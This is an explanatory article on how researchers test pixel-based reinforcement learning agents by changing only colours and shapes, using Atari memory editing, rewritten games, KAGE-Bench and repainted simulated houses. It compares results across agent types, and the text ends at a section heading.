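# Testing pixel-based reinforcement learning agents with controlled changes of colour and shape

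## What does it mean to change only how things look?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then change in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to the probabilities of its actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counted for less. A pixel-based agent chooses its actions from images alone. It has no access to the simulator's list of objects and positions, so it has to recover whatever it needs from the colours on the screen. The first stage of its policy is usually a convolutional network, a neural network that passes small filters over the whole image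 and computes where each one matches. Training shapes these filters and favours any pattern that helps to predict a good action, including a colour that has nothing to do with the task.

A pixel-based agent can master a task and then fail when the colours of the scene change. Researchers use controlled interventions to find out which colours and shapes an agent depends on. They change one property of the environment, hold everything else fixed, and compare the scores.

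*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes a small test of this sort. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm and had learned from 64-by-64-pixel images to push a block across a table to a goal position. With no further training, it then made 100 attempts in each of several altered copies of the scene. It succeeded in 78% of attempts in the original scene, 73% with a red block instead of a black one, 87% with the arm starting closer to the camera, and 0% with a yellow table instead of a white one.

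The five-point drop for the block is too small to mean much, since chance alone produces differences of about that size with 100 attempts per condition. The collapse on the yellow table is not due to chance. But Eysenbach and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and describe a single trained agent, so another training run could give a different result. They guess that the table's colour has such a large effect because the table fills much of the image.

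Later work supports that guess only in part. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find a named object, such as a bed, in simulated houses, then altered the houses while keeping the floor plan, goal and starting positions the same. Repainting the walls, floors and ceilings, which fill most of the view, lowered mean success across eight types of agent from 0.94 to 0.66. But one of the eight, a convolutional network trained from scratch with the standard algorithm PPO, fell from 0.94 to 0.58 when only the goal object changed to another model of the same kind, which alters few pixels. The effect of a change therefore depends on how the policy uses the altered pixels, not only on how much of the view they cover.

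### The hidden state and the renderer

Recolouring a table seems plainly different from, say, making it slippery. A formal version of the difference appears in Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, a set of tests built on a purpose-made platform game. It has four ingredients:

- a hidden state s, which holds everything that matters for control, such as the positions and speeds of the arm and the block;
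- the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s;
- the reward r(s, a);
- a renderer O(o | s, v), the probability that state s appears as image o under the visual setting v.

The agent receives o but never s. Such a system is called a partially observable Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The visual setting v contains everything adjustable about appearance and is an input only to the renderer. A visual shift is a change in v between training and test that leaves P, r and the distribution of starting states unchanged. The yellow table fits this definition, but a new shape fits only if the simulator still computes collisions and distances as before, which designers have to check case by case.

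Write J(π, v) for the expected return of policy π under setting v. The generalisation gap between a training setting v and a test setting v′ is

J(π, v) − J(π, v′),

for the same trained policy, tested zero-shot, that is, without further training. With success rate in place of return, the gap for the robot arm was 5 points for the block and 78 for the table. The number needs company. As Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero, because it is equally bad everywhere. They recommend reporting the gap beside test performance and not in its place. The choice of what to measure matters too: Cherepanov and colleagues found agents that kept moving forward under a visual shift and no longer finished the course.

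In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) explain why a competent policy might depend on v. They use an earlier form of the same framework, with one fixed decision process and a changeable observation function. Their main example is an agent rewarded for moving right in the side-scrolling game Sonic the Hedgehog. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the agent highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points, because the display changes in step with progress through the level. The timer was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task depends on. Covering it with a black rectangle during training raised the mean score on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another,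 with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The gain is real but modest, so the timer accounts for only a small part of the agent's difficulty on unseen levels. Those levels also had new layouts, so this is not a pure test of appearance.

A linear example from the same work shows why training alone may not remove a shortcut. Suppose that the best action is Ks, for some matrix K, and that the observation consists of two blocks of numbers, As and Bs. The matrix A is the same everywhere, and B belongs to the particular level. Both preserve the information in s, so that AᵀA and BᵀB equal the identity. A policy that applies αKAᵀ to the first block and (1 − α)KBᵀ to the second produces the action

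αKs + (1 − α)Ks = Ks.

This is the best action whatever α is, so in training a policy that ignores the level-specific block (α = 1) and one that relies on it entirely (α = 0) perform equally well. If B changes to B′, the second term becomes (1 − α)KBᵀB′s, which is generally wrong, and only the policy with α = 1 is sure to still choose the best action. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent from a random start leaves some weight on the level-specific block.

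### A new renderer acts like a new policy

Cherepanov and colleagues prove a result that makes visual shifts easier to reason about. It concerns reactive policies, those that choose an action from the current image and remember nothing. Fix such a policy π and a visual setting v, and average the policy's action probabilities over all the images that a state can produce:

q(a | s, v) = Σ π(a | o) · O(o | s, v), with the sum running over images o.

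This q, the induced state policy, maps hidden states to action probabilities, although the agent never sees a hidden state. According to the theorem, running π on images under setting v gives the same distribution of states and actions as running q on the hidden states.

A reactive policy's action depends on the hidden state only through the image, so the probability of an action given the state is the average above. The next state depends only on the current state and action, through a P that does not contain v. Both systems start from the same distribution, draw actions with the same probabilities and move by the same rule, so their histories of states and actions have the same distribution. The return is a function of that history, so its expected value is the same in both systems. The same holds for any other measure computed from states and actions, such as distance covered or success.

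A generalisation gap under a visual shift is therefore exactly the difference in performance between two state policies, q(· | s, v) and q(· | s, v′), in the same task. The theorem assumes that P and r stay the same. If they do, the gap must come from the policy responding differently to the new images, though the theorem does not explain why it does so.

A modest change in q can have a larger effect on an agent's results, as an invented example shows. A runner in a platform game meets three pits in a row, and a fall ends the run. The agent jumps correctly at each pit with probability 0.95 under the original colours and 0.80 after a recolouring. By the theorem, the recoloured runs are statistically the same as those of a rule that reads the runner's exact position and gets one jump in five wrong. The chance of clearing all three pits falls from 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 to 0.80³ ≈ 0.51. The expected number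 cleared is p + p² + p³, where p is the probability of a correct jump, and it falls from 2.71 to 1.95. The recolouring therefore reduces correct jumps by 16% per pit, pits cleared by 28% and completed runs by 40%, although the course is no harder.

The figure of 0.80 can be an average. Suppose the new setting draws each pit in one of two shades, chosen at random for each pit, and the agent jumps correctly with probability 0.95 at the first shade and 0.65 at the second. The average is 0.80, and the calculations above still hold. If the game instead picks one shade at the start and keeps it for the whole run, the chance of clearing all three pits is the average of 0.95³ and 0.65³, which is about 0.57 instead of 0.51. The theorem still holds for each shade separately, but we now have to average the results of runs instead of the action probabilities. Cherepanov and colleagues average over episodes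 in this way when they test on a mixture of background colours, with one colour per episode.

Memory adds a similar complication. Many agents act on the last few frames, or carry a summary of everything they have seen. A simple model of such an agent is a finite-state controller, which has a set of memory states, a rule for choosing actions and a rule for updating the memory after each observation. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) notes that these controllers can represent any policy with finite memory. A new renderer affects both the agent's action and what it will remember, because both depend on the image. If the runner's agent fails to register the first recoloured pit, its memory is wrong when it reaches the second, so a single probability attached to the second pit cannot describe its behaviour there.

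The theorem can be extended to agents with memory by including that memory in the state. In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025), a controller and its environment together form a Markov chain over pairs of hidden state and memory state. For an agent that stacks its last k frames, *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) adds the stored observations to the state, which makes the policy memoryless again. The same averaging over images then gives an induced policy on the pairs, which specifies the next memory as well as the next action. Any gap still comes through the images, since P and r still do not contain v. However, the agent no longer behaves, in general, like a fixed rule on the hidden states of the game alone. The main agent in KAGE-Bench sees a single frame, so the original theorem covers it. Some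 of the agents that Srivastava and colleagues tested stack three frames or keep a recurrent memory, so they need the extended version.

### Changed rules and new levels

In a game where the player crosses a busy road, painting the cars another colour is a visual shift. Making them stand still is a dynamics shift, a change in P, even though any single frame may look just like one from training. How unfamiliar the screen looks therefore does not show which kind of change has taken place. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) say the dynamics have shifted when the rule that generates events changes. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule produce ever-changing images but no shift at all. If they begin to move two cells per step, or at random, the dynamics have shifted.

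Any visual shift can also change which states an agent visits. A runner that misjudges a recoloured pit ends up in places it seldom visited in training, and may do badly there for reasons unrelated to colour. By the same reasoning, Wibowo and colleagues count these differences in the states visited as consequences of the shift, not as a further shift.

New levels are a third case, and they are easy to confuse with a visual shift because they also put unfamiliar images on the screen. A level with its pits in different places has the same rules, but the agent starts in a different situation and may need to act differently. Kirk and colleagues' main example is Procgen, a suite of games that generate their own levels. Agents are usually trained on 200 levels and tested on the full range. One random number determines everything about a level, and Kirk and colleagues list Procgen as varying both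 the states and their appearance. If an agent does worse on new Procgen levels, the score doesn't show whether the cause is the new backgrounds, the new layouts or both.

### Is a colour part of the state?

Researchers disagree on where a change of colour belongs in this scheme. Cherepanov and colleagues put the colours of the character, the background and the scenery in the observation process, specifically the renderer. Wibowo and colleagues divide appearance among three components. Object colours, backgrounds and table textures that stay fixed during an episode belong to the initial state, because they are part of the scene that the simulator sets up at reset, so the yellow table is a change of initial state. Moving lights and video backgrounds belong to the transition dynamics. Only changes to the camera, such as its position or field of view, count as changes to the observation mechanism.

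The contextual decision process that Kirk and colleagues use shows that the two descriptions of a static colour are compatible. Its full state consists of an underlying state, which changes from step to step, and a context, which the environment draws at the start of an episode and then holds fixed. The context can include a colour setting, and the function that produces the image takes both parts as input. The test can therefore be described as drawing a different initial full state and showing it through the same function or, if the context is set aside, as keeping the same underlying state and changing the function. The images, actions and scores are identical in either case.

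The theorem requires each image to depend only on the hidden state, but in a moving video background, each frame also constrains the next. The argument therefore works only if the state includes the video's position, much as Wibowo and colleagues' classification suggests, even though the video affects neither the rewards nor the movement of anything that matters to the task. The finer division can also reveal differences between agents. In published results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, on manipulation tasks with a simulated hand, the success rate of a method called VRL3 fell from about 90% in training to 0% under the easier set of colour changes, but to 61% under the easier set of camera changes.

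KAGE-Bench treats a change of appearance as a shift in the observation mechanism, whereas Wibowo and colleagues would put a study that recoloured every object in the scene under "initial state". They report that none of the studies in their survey table tests a shift in the observation mechanism, but this does not mean that none of them tests a change of appearance.

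## How are controlled colour and shape changes made?

To change only the visual setting v, researchers need direct access to it, which many popular environments do not provide. Atari games are the hardest case. Most research on them uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which runs the original game programs on an emulated Atari 2600 console. Researchers have the machine code for these programs but not the source code, so they have no readable line that sets the colour of a car.

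### Editing a running game

The emulator gives access to the console's working memory, which holds only 128 bytes. While a game runs, these bytes contain positions, speeds, scores and often colours, and the game program uses them to draw the next frame. A researcher who knows what a byte does can therefore change the game by overwriting it, without changing the program.

In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out which bytes of memory hold the objects' properties in more than 40 games. They had people and agents play while an image-processing program tracked each object by its colour and location, and they looked for bytes whose values varied with the objects' properties. They also altered bytes directly and recorded what changed on the screen.

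*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of map to create 50 variations of 16 games. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic, and bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Writing 0 into all ten bytes turns every car black without changing how the cars move, because their movement depends on other bytes. Some edits are needed only once, when the game restarts, but others have to be repeated after every step because the game keeps overwriting them.

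Changing the rules is just as easy. Bytes 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars drive in columns, which is a dynamics shift. Changing some bytes has no effect, however. In Pong, bytes 21 and 50 both contain the position of the opponent's paddle, but only changing byte 21 moves the paddle, because the game ignores any new value in byte 50 and overwrites it at the next step.

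Memory editing can change only what the original programmers stored in memory. It can recolour a single row of bricks in Breakout or give either fighter in Boxing one of five colours, but it cannot redraw an object, because the drawings are part of the closed program. It also cannot move the ladders in the climbing game Kangaroo, because their positions are not stored in memory (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026, *JAXtari*).

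HackAtari's second method edits the finished frame. It replaces every pixel of one colour with another colour, and a test script can swap the colours at random. This works for any ALE game and cannot affect the rules, because the pixels change after the game has computed its state. But because the method acts on colours rather than objects, a simple remapping in Pong changes both the opponent's paddle and score, which share a colour. A careless mapping can also make an object invisible by giving it the same colour as its background. Processing every frame is slow, and Delfosse and colleagues recommend the method only for testing agents or building fixed datasets, not for training.

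Whichever method produces it, a new colour may not reach the agent as a colour. Atari agents usually receive frames that have been shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to grey. With the usual weights, the grey level of a pixel is

0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.

A pure red of strength 255 and a pure green of strength 130 both convert to a grey level of about 76. A person would easily notice a car repainted from that red to that green, but the change would make no difference to the agent, because colour changes affect these agents only through brightness.

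### Rewriting the game

Researchers can also get around the closed code by rewriting the game. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, proposed this because emulated games are hard to inspect and alter, and they demonstrated it with a version of Breakout. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *TOYBOX*, had added Space Invaders and the maze game Amidar. Toybox separates the settings that normally stay fixed during an episode from the state that changes between frames. A researcher can pause a game at any point, export its state, edit it and resume play. Tosch and colleagues used this mainly to create new situations, such as launching a ball at each of 72 angles, and not to change how the games look.

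In the original Amidar, the enemies appear to follow fixed routes stored in a table. If a researcher edits the game's memory to move an enemy next to the player, the enemy jumps to the next place on its route. In Toybox's rewrite of the game, the researcher can replace the movement rule, for example with one that makes enemies chase the player when they have a clear view.

Nobody can be sure the copy is exact, because there is no source code to check against and the informal descriptions contain mistakes. For example, the Atari manual for Breakout mentions a row of bricks that does not exist. Tosch and colleagues therefore compared agents trained in each version. They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms and found broadly similar scores and rankings in the two versions of Breakout and Amidar. The scores for Space Invaders were not comparable, because Toybox included only its first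 level. Toybox was also faster. On a laptop, it ran Breakout at 230,000 frames per second, compared with 52,000 for ALE, but these speeds fell to 7,200 and 3,400 through the standard Python interface.

JAXtari applies the same idea to 45 games. Its authors wrote them in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Turning the cars in Freeway black now means replacing a named constant, CAR_COLORS, instead of finding ten bytes. JAXtari has two kinds of modification:

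- An internal modification takes effect before the game is built. It replaces a constant, a rule or an image, and the compiled game then contains the new version from the start.
- A post-step modification leaves the game's own code alone and edits the state after each step.

Both internal and post-step modifications can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo. An internal modification replaces the routine that controls them with one that does nothing, while a post-step modification lets the routine run and then deactivates the monkeys after each step. An internal modification is the natural choice for changing colour or shape because it can replace the game's images.

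In JAXtari, a modification can change an object's shape by replacing its sprite, the picture that represents it in the game. Existing swaps turn the cars in Freeway into bicycles, the chicken into a frog, and the ladders in Kangaroo into ropes or chains. Another package replaces the original artwork with single-coloured rectangles while keeping the game mechanics.

Swapping an object's sprite is a purely visual change only if the object behaves as before. In one example, Delfosse and colleagues replace a thrown coconut with a fireball and also change the object's width and height. The fireball is slightly larger, so an agent that fails to dodge it may be reacting to its appearance or may have less room to avoid it.

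Some of the ready-made modifications also combine several changes. In Kangaroo, "chickens" replaces the monkeys with chickens and also stops the thrown coconuts. In Freeway, "change_sprites" introduces the frog, the bicycles, new lane colours and a green score at once. Researchers who want to isolate one factor have to use the separate components.

To check their copies, Delfosse and colleagues had one language-model agent compile the rules of each game from manuals and documentation. A second agent looked for rules missing from the code and for code that matched no rule. Human experts then played the two versions side by side, and the team compared the learning curves of agents trained on each. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo, the second agent found an undocumented rule that reversing an ice floe normally uses up a block, but not once the igloo is complete. The human experts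 confirmed that the original game does the same.

JAXtari may still differ slightly from ALE in timing, collisions and random events, and Delfosse and colleagues warn that a trained policy does not transfer directly between separately written simulators. Moving an agent trained in ALE to a JAXtari variant may therefore change more than the sprites. The agent has to train on the unmodified JAXtari game first, so that its scores on the original and the variant come from the same simulator.

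In return, the games run faster. The 15 that Delfosse and colleagues timed each reached at least a million steps per second on one GPU, while the fastest ALE version they tested peaked at 360,000 on two server processors. A pixel-based agent can complete 100 million training steps in under an hour.

### A renderer with separate settings

A game designed for these tests can keep its appearance separate from its rules from the start. KAGE-Env, the platform game behind KAGE-Bench, has 93 parameters in one configuration file. They cover the background, the player's character, other characters, distracting shapes, image filters, lighting, the layout and the physics. Users can choose from 128 background images and 27 animated sprites, or make the character one of nine geometric shapes in any of 21 colours.

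A researcher creates a test by copying the training file and changing one entry. If the character is a teal circle in training, replacing "teal" with "pink" changes only its colour, and replacing "circle" with "line" changes only its shape. Neither change affects the game's default character size.

KAGE-Env also sets gravity and jump strength in the same file, so the guarantee that a shift is purely visual comes from how the training and test files are paired. KAGE-Bench contains 34 such pairs in six groups: agent appearance, background, distractors, effects, filters and layout. The only pair in the layout group changes the platforms from cyan to red without moving them.

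The agent-appearance group does not quite fit Cherepanov and colleagues' description of each pair as differing in exactly one parameter. One pair turns the teal circle into a pink line, changing both shape and colour. The group also includes shape-only and colour-only versions of this change, so researchers can compare all three. Another pair replaces the circle with an animated skeleton, but no other pairs test the parts of that change separately.

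Cherepanov and colleagues first tried many settings on a standard PPO agent, then chose the 34 pairs to range from harmless to severe. The pairs are therefore not a random sample of possible changes. The researchers present them as a reference set, not a universal ranking of difficulty.

KAGE-Env can run 65,536 copies of the game at once on a single GPU, at up to 33 million steps per second. Training is far slower, at about 52,000 steps per second, because the agent's network has to process the images and learn from them. Simulation takes up little of the training time, but the full set of experiments, with ten training runs for each of the 34 pairs, still took about 500 GPU-hours.

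KAGE-Env has no original game to copy, so fidelity means something different for it. It is simple by design, so that agents can learn the task and their failures are easier to interpret. Atari games, by contrast, have the advantage that professional developers made them for human players, so researchers did not shape the tasks to suit an experiment.

### Changing houses and robot tasks

Three-dimensional simulators usually store an object's geometry separately from its surface material, so researchers can repaint a wall without moving it. Srivastava and colleagues used this in their tests on simulated houses from ProcTHOR, a generated collection. Starting from a training house, they varied six factors: the materials of walls, floors and ceilings; the lighting; the sky; the goal object; the other objects; and clutter, meaning two to eight small items placed on existing surfaces. They tested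 the changes one at a time and in growing combinations, using the same version of each change throughout.

New materials change only colour and texture. Srivastava and colleagues changed an object by replacing it with another model of the same type, such as a different bed. The new model has its own shape and surface, so this test cannot show whether an agent relied on the bed's shape or its colour. Separating the two would take two more versions, one with the old shape and a new material and one with the new shape and the old material.

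Geometry also matters to the task, because a larger bed could block a path. Srivastava and colleagues swapped the goal only in the four of their five houses where they had a replacement with the same footprint. They checked in the simulator that the agent could still reach the same positions.

A 3D test of this kind samples far fewer values of a factor than KAGE-Env can. Each house had only one repainted version, so the result for "new surfaces" depends partly on which materials that version used.

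Two older sets of tests, both from 2021, change how continuous-control tasks look. In these tasks, the agent moves a simulated robot by setting continuous quantities such as the force at each joint. The Distracting Control Suite, by Stone and colleagues, adds several kinds of visual distraction. Hansen and Wang's DMControl Generalization Benchmark randomises colours or places a moving video behind the robot. The physics engine does not use the image, so these changes do not affect how the robot responds to an action.

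A video background is a single setting, but it introduces new colours, edges, textures and movement all at once. If an agent fails, the test can link the failure to the video but not to specific properties of it. According to Cherepanov and colleagues, the Distracting Control Suite also covers only a small set of factors, and broad sweeps over them require a lot of computation in its simulator.

These overlays don't change the robot's shape. A physics engine typically uses the shape of a leg to detect when it touches the ground, so a thicker leg would change the simulated physics as well as the image.

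### Choosing a technique

| Technique | Isolating one factor | Fidelity to the original task | Speed | Colour or shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory editing (HackAtari) | Good if the factor has its own bytes | Runs the original game | Little extra cost | Colour, but not new drawings |
| Pixel remapping (HackAtari) | Never alters the rules, but affects all objects of one colour | Runs the original game | Slow | Colour only |
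| Rewritten games (JAXtari) | Good if the modification makes only one change | Close copy, not exact | At least 1 million steps per second in the games timed | Both |
| Separate settings (KAGE-Env) | Very good, with one entry changed per test | New game, so no original | Up to 33 million steps per second | Both, separately |
| New materials and models (simulated houses) | Good for surfaces, weaker for objects | Same floor plan and goal | Slower than the 2D games | Both, but together when a model changes |
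| Overlays (control tasks) | Good for plain colours, weak for videos | Same physics and rewards | Costly for broad sweeps | Colour and background |

The best technique depends on the question. HackAtari is the natural choice for testing an agent already trained in ALE, because it keeps the game on which the agent learned. JAXtari is better suited to questions about an object's shape in an Atari-style game, but requires training a new agent. KAGE-Env gives the cleanest comparison between shape and colour, but in a much simpler world.

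Shape is harder to change than colour with nearly all of these techniques, because a car's outline often determines what it hits, while its colour usually doesn't affect the game's rules. To change only the visible shape, the designer has to make the simulator draw one shape and compute collisions with another, or find a replacement that fits the same space.

### Why new Procgen levels do not isolate appearance

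Procgen can generate practically endless new backgrounds and objects without any editing, but the random seed for each level sets the layout as well as the appearance, so changing the seed does not change colour or shape alone.

Write J(s, v) for a fixed policy's expected return on layout s with appearance v. Suppose that the agent trained on level 1, with layout s₁ and appearance v₁, and then meets level 2, with s₂ and v₂. The difference between its results is

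J(s₁, v₁) − J(s₂, v₂) = [J(s₁, v₁) − J(s₁, v₂)] + [J(s₁, v₂) − J(s₂, v₂)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the appearance while keeping the old layout, and the second is the effect of then changing the layout. Both contain J(s₁, v₂), the return on the old layout with the new appearance, but neither of the two Procgen levels has that combination.

Suppose the return falls from 10 on level 1 to 6 on level 2. The missing value is the return with level 1's layout and level 2's appearance. If it is 10, the layout accounts for the whole drop. If it is 6, the appearance does. If it is 4, the new appearance lowers the return by 6 and the easier layout raises it by 2.

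Testing on thousands of levels makes the average drop in performance more precise but does not show how much of it comes from layout and how much from appearance. To separate the two, a researcher would have to alter the generator so that layout and appearance each have their own random seed, and could then change a level's appearance while keeping its layout.

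## Which changes in appearance hurt agents most?

Two studies from 2026 changed one visual factor at a time and measured how much each change hurt performance. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a standard agent on the 34 training and test pairs of KAGE-Bench, a platform game, and Srivastava and colleagues tested eight types of agent in altered ProcTHOR houses. In both studies, new colours over large parts of the scene could greatly reduce performance, while extra objects usually had little effect. Lighting changes severely impaired agents in the platform game but hardly affected those in the houses.

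### One setting at a time in a platform game

In KAGE-Bench, the character runs to the right over uneven ground. An ideal run covers about 500 units of distance in an episode of 500 steps, and a run succeeds if it covers 490. The agent uses a convolutional network trained with PPO and sees one 128-by-128-pixel colour image at each step. For every pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents for 25 million steps each. The ten differed only in their training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the network's initial weights.

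The main measure is the relative loss of success:

(success in the training setting − success after the change) ÷ success in the training setting.

If success falls from 0.90 to 0.45, for example, the loss is 50%. The averages below use each run's best score at any point in training.

| Group | Pairs | Success in training setting | Success after change | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
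| Filters over the whole image | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 21% |
| Layout colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30% |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4% |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2% |

Filters reduce success the most, while new backgrounds cause the largest drop in distance. With a filter over the image, the character still covers 88% of its former distance on average but rarely finishes. This is partly because success is defined so strictly that the character can waste only about ten steps, so a few stalls are enough to make it fail.

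Removing all colour with a filter reduced the success rate of the ten agents trained for this pair from 1.00 to 0.02, although they still covered 436 units on average. Rotating every hue by 180°, which turns cyan into red, reduced success by 98.8%, so the agents finished about 1% of episodes. A rule that always runs right and jumps, without looking at the screen, finishes 59%.

### Backgrounds, and what the agent saw in training

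Changing the background reduced agents' success by 53.3% on average, but the loss depended heavily on the training background. In five of the ten pairs of training and test backgrounds, the agent trained on plain black and lost between 92.2% and 99.0% of its success. The smallest of these losses came from changing black to purple. In the other five pairs, the agent trained on colours or pictures and lost at most 18.8%.

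Two of the pairs use the same test backgrounds (purple, lime and indigo) but different training backgrounds. Scores for agents trained on black fell from 0.90 to 0.01, a loss of 98.9%. Scores for agents trained on red, green and blue fell from 0.80 to 0.65, a loss of 18.8%, although these agents had not seen any of the test colours either.

Variety is only part of the explanation, however. Agents trained on a single picture lost only 9.6% when another picture replaced it. Training on three pictures eliminated the loss, but training on one already gave most of the benefit.

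Black may be an unusually bad background to learn from. In a game with a black background, every pixel that isn't black belongs to the ground, the character or some other object. A policy can therefore treat any non-black pixel as part of something solid, which works until the background changes to purple. A detailed background picture rules out this shortcut. This explanation fits the results, but Cherepanov and colleagues did not test it. No pair uses a plain colour other than black for training, so the results cannot separate the effect of black from the effect of having only one colour.

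### The character, its copies and the ground

Changing the character did much less harm. Turning a teal circle pink reduced success by 14.1%, and turning it into a teal line reduced success by 30.0%. Changing both colour and shape reduced it by 31.3%, hardly more than changing shape alone. These results come from separate sets of training runs, which were not equally successful. Agents in the colour test reached 0.99 in training, while those in the shape test averaged 0.70 with a standard error of 0.15. The figures suggest that shape mattered more than colour, but ten runs per pair are too few to say by how much.

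Recolouring the ground had a much larger effect. When the platforms went from cyan to red, agents lost 62.8% of their success but only 4% of their distance. The agent has to recognise the ground to time its jumps, but it doesn't need to identify the character, which is always on the screen.

The character's looks can matter when the level contains distractors, especially ones that resemble it. When the character was a skeleton, filling the level with other skeletons or a mixture of figures lowered performance by at most 1.4%. Figures that followed the camera, and so never left the screen, lowered it by 14.4% when they were a mixture and by 31.4% when they were all skeletons. When the character was a teal circle, drifting indigo circles lowered performance by 42.4%, and seven shapes with exactly the character's shape and colour lowered it by 92.0%.

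The agent performed fairly well when its character changed colour but failed when the screen contained copies of it. One explanation is that the policy locates the character by whatever stands out from the background, which would still work for a lone pink circle but not for a teal circle among seven others.

### Augmentation in the platform game

Augmentation means randomly altering training images so that the agent learns to ignore such changes. Cherepanov and colleagues tried several forms of it on eight of the hardest pairs.

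The most successful version pasted rectangles of random colour over the images and left the learning algorithm, PPO, unchanged. Its agents had a success of 1.00 in the training setting of every pair. After the change in appearance, they did better than plain PPO in seven of the eight pairs, but their success was still low. It rose from 0.06 to 0.34 with seven copies of the character on screen, from 0.04 to 0.23 with four added lights, and from 0.01 to 0.03 with rotated hues. Part of the gain may come from more reliable learning, since plain PPO averaged between 0.60 and 0.95 in the same training settings.

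The exception was the recoloured ground, where the augmented agents did far worse than plain PPO (0.04 against 0.32). Cherepanov and colleagues do not explain this result. Perhaps agents that have learned to ignore patches of unfamiliar colour also ignore platforms of unfamiliar colour.

Four other methods did not learn the game, with training success of about 0.01. One was PPO with images randomly cropped and stretched back to full size. The others were CURL, DrQ and SVEA, which learn from stored past experience and also use altered images. Cherepanov and colleagues blame alterations that move things on the screen, because the agent has to judge its distance from an edge to time a jump. Some crops cut the character out entirely.

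The evidence for this is strongest in the cropping version of PPO, because it uses the same learning algorithm as the version that succeeded. CURL, DrQ and SVEA also use a different kind of algorithm, so their failure could have other causes. An augmentation method can therefore be harmless in one task and make the agent fail in another, depending on whether the agent needs information from positions on the screen.

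### Eight types of agent in repainted houses

The goal in the house study was a bed, a fridge or a television, depending on the house. At each step an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 30° or tilt its camera. It succeeded if it got within 1.5 metres of the goal, with the goal in view, before 200 steps had passed. Each agent trained for 300,000 steps in a single house, with the goal always in the same place. Srivastava and colleagues trained five agents of each type in each of five houses, 200 in all. They tested every agent from the same 25 starting positions before and after each change.

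The eight types combine three ingredients:

- PPO alone, as in KAGE-Bench, and PPO with colour jitter, an augmentation that varies brightness, contrast, saturation and hue from one training episode to the next.
- PPO on top of a frozen encoder, an image network that other researchers trained on large image collections and that stays unchanged while the agent learns. The encoders were I-JEPA, MAE and DINOv2.
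- Agents with a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions. DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct the image, while TD-MPC2 predicts only what it needs for planning. One version of TD-MPC2 used DINOv2 as its encoder.

The table gives success rates after each change on its own, and after all of them together.

| Agent | Unchanged | Clutter | Lighting | Sky | Other objects | Goal object | Surfaces | All |
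|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| PPO, colour jitter | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| PPO + I-JEPA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| PPO + MAE | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| PPO + DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
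| TD-MPC2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| TD-MPC2 + DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The goal-object column covers only the four houses with a suitable replacement. The single-change columns leave out five DreamerV3 runs that never learned their training house, but the last column includes them.

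New surfaces on the walls, floors and ceilings did the most harm to every type of agent except plain PPO, which a new goal object harmed just as much. The effect varied widely between houses. Averaged over the eight types, new surfaces lowered success from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another. The overall ranking does not depend on the worst house, because leaving out any one house still gives an average loss of at least 21 percentage points from new surfaces and no more than 10 from any other single change.

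Repainting may also remove useful landmarks. These agents always trained in the same house, so they could use a particular wall to work out where they were. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that missing landmarks may explain part of the loss in performance. An agent trained in many houses could not have relied on landmarks in this way.

### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

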